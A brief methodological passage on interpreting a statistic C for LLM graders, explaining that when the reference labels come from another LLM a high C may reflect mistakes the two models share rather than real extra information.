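A high value of *C* normally suggests that a grader uses relevant information beyond the coded cues, because the part of its judgements that the linear model doesn't explain matches the unexplained part of the truth. But if the "truth" is a set of labels from another LLM, *C* may be high because the two models make the same mistakes. An evaluator who wants to treat *C* as evidence that a grader uses such information needs reference labels that don't come from a similar model.
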